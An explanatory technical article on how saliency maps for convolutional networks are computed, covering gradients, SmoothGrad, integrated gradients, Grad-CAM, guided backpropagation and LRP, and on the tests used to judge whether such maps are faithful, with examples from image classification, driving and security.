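# Saliency maps as explanations of convolutional networks in security and autonomous driving

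## How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of a neural network's input, that ranks those elements by their importance to one of the network's outputs. For a photograph, the map is an image of the same size that is brighter where the pixels matter more to the output. A saliency map drawn in colour is called a heat map. Researchers developed the basic technique around 2010 for networks that classify images, and engineers have since applied it to networks that steer cars, recognise traffic signs, flag malicious software and recover encryption keys from power measurements. The output of such a network does not show what in the input produced it, and a saliency map is an attempt to provide part of that explanation.

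Saliency maps can be computed in many ways, and two methods can produce different maps for the same network and image, partly because "importance" is ambiguous. A pixel can be important because a small change in it would change the output a lot, or because removing it would. Much of the confusion about saliency maps comes from mistaking one of these quantities for the other.

### Convolutional networks

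A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes its input through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer a filter, which is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, slides across the input. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The grid of results is a feature map. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right, for example, gives a feature map with high values wherever the image goes from dark to light. In the notation of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, simplified to a filter that moves one step at a time, the value of feature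 map $o$ at position $(i, j)$ is

$$c_{i,j,o} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the stack of maps coming in, $u$ counts through that stack, and $\theta$ holds the weights, which the network learns from examples.

The next layer slides its own filters over these feature maps, so it responds to larger patches of the original image and to more complicated patterns. The network shrinks the maps along the way, either by moving the filter several steps at a time or by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which set out the plain gradient method, used a typical network with five convolutional layers, the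 first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each. Fully connected layers followed, ending in 1,000 outputs, one for each kind of object in a training set of 1.2 million images.

A saliency method explains a single number that the network computes. In a classifier, that number is usually the score of one class, so a network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 different maps for the same photograph. Researchers mostly use the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A class's probability rises when its own score rises or when the scores of other classes fall, so a map of the probability mixes the two effects. In a driving network, the number may be a steering angle.

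A saliency map applies to one network, one input and one output, and it shows locations but not the network's reasoning. If the bright pixels lie on a stop sign, the map does not show whether the network responded to the shape, the colour or the lettering.

The term has an older meaning in computer vision, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a picture draw a person's eyes. The two kinds of map can differ. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared maps from a network that answers questions about pictures with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is weak but above the zero expected from random maps. A map with a low correlation may still be accurate, because it should show what the network depends on, which may be something no person would look at.

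Saliency is also easy to confuse with attention weights, which some networks compute and multiply by their own intermediate values. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector that reweights its feature maps in this way to favour the visible body parts of partly hidden people. These weights help produce the network's output, whereas an engineer computes a saliency map on a finished network without changing how it runs. Attention weights also don't cover every route by which an input affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a language network with attention, where a word can also influence the result through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

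### The plain gradient

Suppose a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^{T} I + b$. The size of each weight would then show how strongly its pixel affects the score. A CNN is far from linear, but any smooth function looks nearly linear close up, and Simonyan and colleagues use this to approximate the score around a particular image $I_0$ by

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}$$

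The vector $w$ is the gradient. It holds one derivative for each input value, which is the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes. The computation has four steps.

1. Feed the image through the network and store the values in every layer.
2. Choose one output.
3. Run backpropagation, the algorithm that training uses to find how the error depends on the weights, and carry it all the way down to the pixels.
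4. A colour pixel now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's score: $M_{ij} = \max_{c} |w_{ij,c}|$.

In step 3, the signal passes backwards through the network layer by layer. At a ReLU, it continues only where the unit's input was positive. At a pooling layer, it goes only to the position that held the largest value. At a convolutional layer, the algorithm slides the same filter, flipped, over the incoming signal. The method needs only one backward pass, so it takes very little computation.

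Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, which usually helps with photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrate the reason with a ball. A dark ball against a bright background tends to give negative derivatives and a white ball against a dark one positive derivatives, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. The sign is informative and worth keeping when the object always has the same colour, as in a set of white handwritten digits.

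Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects. They used the brightest pixels to start a colour-based segmentation, then drew a box round the result. Their network had learned from image labels alone, and its error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on object positions. Gradients therefore fall on the object often enough to be useful, but they tend to pick out only its most distinctive part, so the team needed segmentation to recover the rest.

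### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look grainy, with bright specks scattered over regions that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues say that nobody can tell in advance whether the specks are a defect of the method or a true record of what the network responds to. They conjecture that the derivatives fluctuate with changes in the image too small to be meaningful. To illustrate this, they added noise too faint for a person to see to one image and tracked the derivatives with respect to a single pixel as the image moved from the original to the noisy copy. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image along the way correctly.

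SmoothGrad averages the fluctuation out. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps were clearest when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 percent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change when $n$ exceeded 50. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods, including integrated gradients.

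The evidence for SmoothGrad is a visual inspection of 200 random images, in which its inventors judged its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to measure against. The averaging also slightly changes what the map measures, from the network's response at this image to its average response in the neighbourhood. Part of that neighbourhood may lie outside the set of possible images, since noise can make an almost white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining grain in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples and estimates their share at up to 12.62 percent.

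### Gradient times input

Smooth or not, a gradient measures sensitivity. To estimate how much an input contributed, the simplest step is to multiply each derivative by the value of the input it belongs to:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this product in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model.

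The gradient and gradient times input can rank the same variables in opposite orders. Take $f = 3a + 0.1b$ at the point $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$, where $f = 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so it ranks $a$ first by a factor of thirty. Gradient times input is 0.3 for $a$ and 1.0 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ first. Both rankings are correct, because $f$ is more sensitive to a small change in $a$ even though $b$ contributes most of the 1.3. The gradient also depends on the units. If $b$ were recorded in units a hundred times larger, its value would be 0.1 and its coefficient 10. The gradient would then rank $b$ above $a$, while the products would stay at 0.3 and 1.0.

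Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any input of zero a score of zero, however much the network depends on it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as 0, the map of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They add that the product looks sharper than the gradient partly because it contains the photograph's own edges, which a viewer may wrongly attribute to the network.

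### Integrated gradients

A harder problem is that the gradient vanishes when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$, the only input, went to zero. The same thing can happen in a classifier once it has ample evidence for a class. Small changes in the decisive feature then make no difference to the output, so the derivative with respect to that feature is 0 even though the feature is strongly present.

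Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adding up gradients all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For an image with a black baseline, this means fading the image in from black and recording how the score responds to each pixel at every brightness. In the one-variable example, the baseline is 0 and the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the output.

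A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With five points in this example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), two of the slopes are 1 and three are 0, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 25 points, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most networks, and up to 1,000 for a translation system.

The exact match in the example holds in general. For any network whose output is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores satisfy

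$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It lets users check the arithmetic, because if the scores don't add up to the difference, $m$ is too small. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it also gives the size and sign of each score a meaning, as a share of a known total. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They could report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46 percent of the score for one molecule and all other pairs for −3 percent, which they could not have done with a plain gradient.

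They justify the method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad map from a badly behaved network. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one element and produce different outputs, that element must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom on the flat function above. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give equal outputs for every input must receive equal maps, even if they are built differently.

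The axioms do not determine which path to take from baseline to input, since every path gives scores that add up correctly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole credit of 1, because $x_1$ is always the smaller variable along the straight line. Another method, from economics, switches the variables on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They favour the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. Mathematicians later derived the same formula from other sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each of these derivations assumes the class of methods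 and the path in advance.

### Grad-CAM

The methods so far give one score per pixel. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to parts of objects and still keep their position in the image; the fully connected layers after it lose the position. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the chosen output $y$ with respect to every value $A^k_{ij}$ in each feature map $A^k$, and average it over the $Z$ positions of that map. This yields one weight per feature map:

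$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then add the feature maps together with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map $L$ is coarse. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so when the software stretches $L$ over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The averaging can also hide a feature map's influence, because a map that supports the output in one corner of the image and opposes it in another can end up with a weight near zero.

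The map is specific to the output. For a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for the answer "red" highlights the lower body and the map for "yellow" highlights the cap. The final ReLU helps by removing positions with negative totals, which Selvaraju and colleagues reason probably belong to other classes. They found that maps made without the ReLU sometimes also highlighted other objects. They also offer a variant that shows opposing evidence. It reverses the sign of the gradient before averaging, and so highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

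### Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU wherever the unit's input was positive. Springenberg and colleagues also require the signal from the layer above to be positive, and otherwise set it to zero. This removes every path through which a unit lowers the output, and the resulting maps are strikingly crisp. However, they are no longer gradients of any function, and Springenberg and colleagues call the quantity an "imputed version" of the gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph were nearly identical. They also showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which object each map depicted. The workers were right in 44.44 percent of cases with guided backpropagation alone and in 61.23 percent when it was multiplied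 by a Grad-CAM map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets out to divide up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the whole output score as the "relevance" of the last unit and hand it down layer by layer, so that the total stays the same at every level. In the basic rule a unit $k$ divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to what each one supplied, its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

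$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

If a unit with relevance 3 received $+4$ from one source and $-1$ from another, the sources get relevance $+4$ and $-1$, respectively. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can distribute relevance in more than one way while preserving the total. Bach and colleagues show that sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size also preserves the total, but gives every pixel the same sign, which is implausible for most images. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and a paper that reports using "LRP" without stating the rules leaves out part of its method. Practitioners also mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which studies networks that examine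 tissue samples, uses one rule for the fully connected layer and another for the convolutional layers.

LRP is also closely related to the gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that in a network built from ReLUs and pooling, with the constant terms included in the denominators, the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input. However, LRP is not implementation invariant, so two networks with identical behaviour can receive different maps. VisualBackProp, an NVIDIA method common in work on driving, differs more from the gradient methods than LRP does, because it multiplies averaged feature maps and uses no gradient.

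### When the output is a steering angle

Nearly all of these methods were developed for classifiers, where a high score means the class is present and a low score means it is absent. The sign of a steering angle instead gives a direction. If positive angles mean right and negative angles mean left, a positive derivative means that brightening the pixel turns the car further to the right, and a negative derivative means further to the left. Taking the derivative's absolute value keeps both kinds of pixel but loses the direction.

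Grad-CAM works less well for steering because its ReLU removes regions where the weighted sum is negative. Suppose a positive output means steering right, a car is in the middle of its lane, and the network has two relevant feature maps. One responds to the left lane marking and has a weight of $+0.5$, because the car should steer right when that marking is close. The other responds to the right marking and has a weight of $-0.5$. If each has an activation of 2 at its marking, the weighted sum is $+1$ at the left marking and $-1$ at the right. The ReLU keeps the left marking and erases the right one, although the car goes straight because the two balance. If the programmers had defined left as positive, the map would show the right marking instead. The argument for the ReLU is that negative regions belong to other classes, but there are no other classes here. An engineer can leave the ReLU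 out and draw the two signs in different colours, or compute a second map with the gradient reversed, as in the variant that Selvaraju and colleagues propose for opposing evidence.

A steering angle of zero also causes problems for methods that divide up the output. In a classifier with a threshold at zero, a zero output means complete uncertainty, and Bach and colleagues measure contributions from that point. A steering angle of zero is a definite command to go straight on, but it leaves these methods with almost nothing to divide. Versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and when the angle is small compared with that constant, the whole map fades, even though both lane markings are keeping the car on course. Integrated gradients explains the difference between the angle for this frame and the angle for a black baseline image, so a user has to know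 what the network does with the black image to interpret the scores.

### Bytes, power traces and the choice of baseline

A CNN can also slide its filters along a sequence. In a program file, the counterpart of a pixel is a byte, a whole number from 0 to 255. These numbers are codes, so byte 117 is not slightly more of anything than byte 116. These networks commonly look up each byte in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings, and run the filters over the vectors. There is no derivative with respect to the byte, so the software differentiates with respect to the coordinates of its vector and combines the results into one score per byte. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in the vector, but the shifted vector generally does not correspond to any byte. Text has the same structure, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to a CNN that classifies documents,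 giving each input variable a score for or against the class.

A power trace records how much power a chip draws, sampled at regular intervals while it runs. Each moment in the trace corresponds to a pixel in an image. The values are true quantities, so the gradient has its ordinary meaning, which is how the output would change if the chip had drawn slightly more power at that moment.

The choice of baseline causes problems for both kinds of input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the output at the baseline should be near zero and that the baseline should contain no signal. The second condition is needed because an image can meet the first and still contain signal. For example, a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, but using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. For object recognition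 they recommend a black image, which meets both conditions and is itself a possible photograph. As with gradient times input, however, black pixels always score zero, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for them.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline that replaces every word's vector with zeros. No word has that vector, so the baseline is not a valid input, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, and the zero vector is the shortest possible. This argument looks weaker for bytes. The value 0 may be padding in one part of a file and part of an address or an instruction in another, so the length of its vector cannot reflect its importance in both places. Filling the file with byte 0 is no better, because the network may have learned something from long runs of zeros. For a power trace, a row of zeros would represent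 a chip that draws no current, which no working chip does.

An average is often a more sensible baseline than zero. In DNA, for example, each position holds one of four letters, so an input of zeros never occurs. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore adjusted the first layer's weights so that an input of zeros produced the average response over the four letters. Their network had to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, appeared together in a sequence of 200 letters. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, gave large scores to both patterns, whereas gradient times input missed GATA. For a power trace, the analogous baseline would be the mean of many recordings. Another option is to draw many baselines at random from real data and average the resulting maps. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged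 scores then add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines.

The choice of baseline can change which variable gets the higher score. In the earlier example, $f = 3a + 0.1b$ at $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$, integrated gradients gives 0.3 to $a$ and 1.0 to $b$ when both baselines are zero. If $b$ is instead a power reading that sits near 10 in every recording, and the researcher uses 10 as its baseline, the score of $b$ drops to 0 while the score of $a$ is still 0.3.

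## How to test whether a map is faithful

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what drives the network's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no true map to compare with. Researchers have therefore built indirect tests, which often give conflicting results for the same method.

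### Why a sensible-looking map proves little

A saliency map might outline the object in an image whatever the network has learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the object, and it has no access to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to it. People tend to trust a map that outlines the object they would have looked at themselves, so they may take the outline as confirmation that the network relied on that object.

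They trace the effect to the convolution itself. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the responses. Its derivative with respect to the pixel at $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit patch of sky the response is the same at every position, so all nine values of $a$ agree and every pixel gets the same derivative. Along a roofline some of the nine differ, and the derivative changes. The roofline therefore tends to show up in the map even if the nine weights are random.

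Adebayo and colleagues also confirmed that multiplying the gradient by the input makes the photograph's edges appear in the map. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of its gradient, the structure of the image still dominated the product.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a method for explaining networks should give a different map when the network is different. Their first test replaced the learned weights with random ones in stages, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They ran the test on Inception v3, which took 17 stages, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity with the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without the signs, and with SSIM,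 an index from image processing that compares two images patch by patch.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM gave the same maps as before, even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient times input. The shape of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With the signs included, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a user who looks only at brightness would miss.

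*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on eight methods and found that every method that leaves the backpropagated gradient unmodified responds to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the approach to networks that both locate and name objects.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did differ. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In maps from integrated gradients and gradient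 times input, the signs of the scores changed but the digit was still clearly visible, so an analyst could have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

Whether a method passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passes and guided backpropagation fails, yet on Inception v3 the two methods' SSIM curves are both high and close together.

### Objections to the scrambling test

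Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the outcome of the sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a network with random weights may respond to it, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps can therefore agree even if the method works perfectly. Much the same is true of photographs with one centred object.

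Researchers built tasks in which the correct map has to differ from a random network's. In one task, an image of a digit may also contain a rectangle or circle. One network learns to name the digit and another learns to identify the added shape. In a harder task, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

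Their evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, the practice that Adebayo and colleagues wanted to replace. It still shows that guided backpropagation maps depend at least partly on the network. This is probably compatible with the earlier finding that the method gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph. A network that has learned to ignore the baboon has little activity in that part of the image for any method to trace, while a network that recognises both cats and dogs responds to both.

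Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different problem, which is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produced pure noise, the maps before and after scrambling would be unrelated, $\sigma_{AB}$ would be about zero, and the method would get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from their grain.

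Scrambling from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change higher up can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of weak activations, multiplied by random weights, contributes more to the next unit than a group of strong ones whose total is positive. Their formula gives about 3 percent when the groups are the same size and the strong activations are ten times as large. When they scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, a classifier whose skip connections carry signals past some of the layers, the class scores barely changed, so a faithful map should barely change either.

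They conclude that the test is useful only as pass or fail. A map that does not respond to scrambling at all counts against the method, but a bigger response does not mean that one method is better than another.

### Removing the pixels that the map marks

A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall further than when the same number of pixels is removed at random. The insertion version starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, the prediction should recover quickly. Warnecke and colleagues use a version of the removal test among their criteria for explanations of malware detectors.

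*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports typical deletion and insertion results for Grad-CAM over 200 test images. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the network's confidence curve of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. Inserting pixels gave areas of 0.888 and 0.605, respectively. Grad-CAM thus found pixels that mattered to this network, although beating a random order is a weak test.

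A test that blurs parts of the image can rank methods in the reverse order of the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers, including Binder, invented LRP, but guided backpropagation, which is not their method, also did well.

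Results also depend on how the tester removes the pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists as factors the size of the removed patches, the values that replace them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop diseases, found insertion more informative than deletion on pictures where a leaf fills most of the frame, because deleting a small, compact region reveals little when the evidence covers the whole leaf.

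A deeper objection to deleting pixels is that an image full of grey holes resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels carried information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the strangeness of the images. Another way to avoid the problem is to move the marked part of the image instead of deleting it, as NVIDIA did with PilotNet, its end-to-end driving network.

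### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), on that observation.

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their test accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal, and after removal in the order given by an edge detector.

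One test removes the pixels that a saliency map ranks as most important, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" used this test to compare 18 variants of saliency methods on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets.

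The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level and on every dataset, and none of them beat the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat random removal by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

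Squaring a single map, without averaging, raised the basic methods to slightly better than random. This suggests that the original rankings kept the signs, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative ranked among the least important. The poor result may therefore come partly from how the testers ranked pixels, though the wide gap between a squared single map and SmoothGrad-Squared shows that averaging matters too.

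Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found Grad-CAM among the best methods under ROAR, while removing up to 70 percent of the pixels in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similar result and notes that integrated gradients performs poorly on this test despite satisfying its axioms.

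Grad-CAM's success may be partly due to its coarseness. The 2021 study tested this by smoothing the maps of its own method, which raised their score to Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and also in ROAD, a later test that replaces the removed pixels with more natural values. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a solid block destroys more of it than removing scattered points.

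*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a network retrained on images with the marked pixels removed can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can use to identify the bird.

A further objection, from *GANMEX* (2020), is that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to the network under examination. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues devised to support retraining illustrates the difference. Each data point has 16 features,

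$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and a linear model has to predict the sign of $z$. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$, while the disturbance $\eta$ enters all 16. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 features without $z$ at the top. Without retraining, removing these 12 quickly ruins the model's accuracy, which makes the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy holds until they are all gone, and Hooker and colleagues take this as the correct verdict. Yet the original model generally does use the 12 features, because they let it estimate $\eta$ and subtract it. The ranking is wrong about where $z$ is, but it is partly right about what this particular model depends on. A safety engineer usually wants to know the latter.

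### Changing something that should not matter

Instead of removing something important, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed something irrelevant. They took a network that reads handwritten digits with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and made a copy for the same images coded from −1 to 0. Every input is now shifted by a constant $m = -1$. To compensate, they changed the constant term of each unit in the first layer:

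$$b_2 = b_1 - \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{w}^{T}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}) + b_2 = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x} + b_1$$

All later values are identical, and so are the outputs and the gradients. A reliable method should give both networks the same map.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Suppose the derivative is 0.2 at a white pixel of the digit and 0.1 at a black pixel of the background. In the first coding, where white is 1 and black is 0, the products are $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ and $0 \times 0.1 = 0$, so only the digit gets a score. In the second, where white is 0 and black is -1, they are $0 \times 0.2 = 0$ and $-1 \times 0.1 = -0.1$, so only the background gets a score. The basic form of LRP changed in the same way. SmoothGrad passes only if the method it averages passes. Grad-CAM was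 not part of the experiment, but it has to pass because it uses only feature maps and their gradients, which are the same in both networks.

Integrated gradients produced different maps for the two codings when the baseline was an array of zeros, which means black in one coding and white in the other. The maps matched when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried. Users can avoid this by applying the same shift to the baseline, which leaves the difference $x - x'$, and therefore the map, unchanged. The experiment thus shows mainly that the baseline needs a real-world meaning, such as "a black image", and less that integrated gradients is unstable. Engineers routinely rescale camera images before a network receives them, so a published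 map made with gradient times input or LRP is hard to interpret without the details of the rescaling.

Imperceptible changes to a single image can also alter its map, which gives attackers an opening.

### Which methods hold up

No method does well everywhere. In the table, a dash means that none of these studies ran the test.

| Method | Scrambled weights or labels | Removal, same network | Removal, retrained network | Constant shift |
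|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random | Unaffected |
| SmoothGrad (of gradients) | Map changes | – | No better than random; squared version far better | Unaffected |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP | – | Affected |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random | Depends on baseline |
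| Grad-CAM | Map changes, though little by SSIM | Better than random | Good on small images, with a possible bias in its favour | Unaffected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes, except on specially built tasks | Good | Worse than random | Unaffected |
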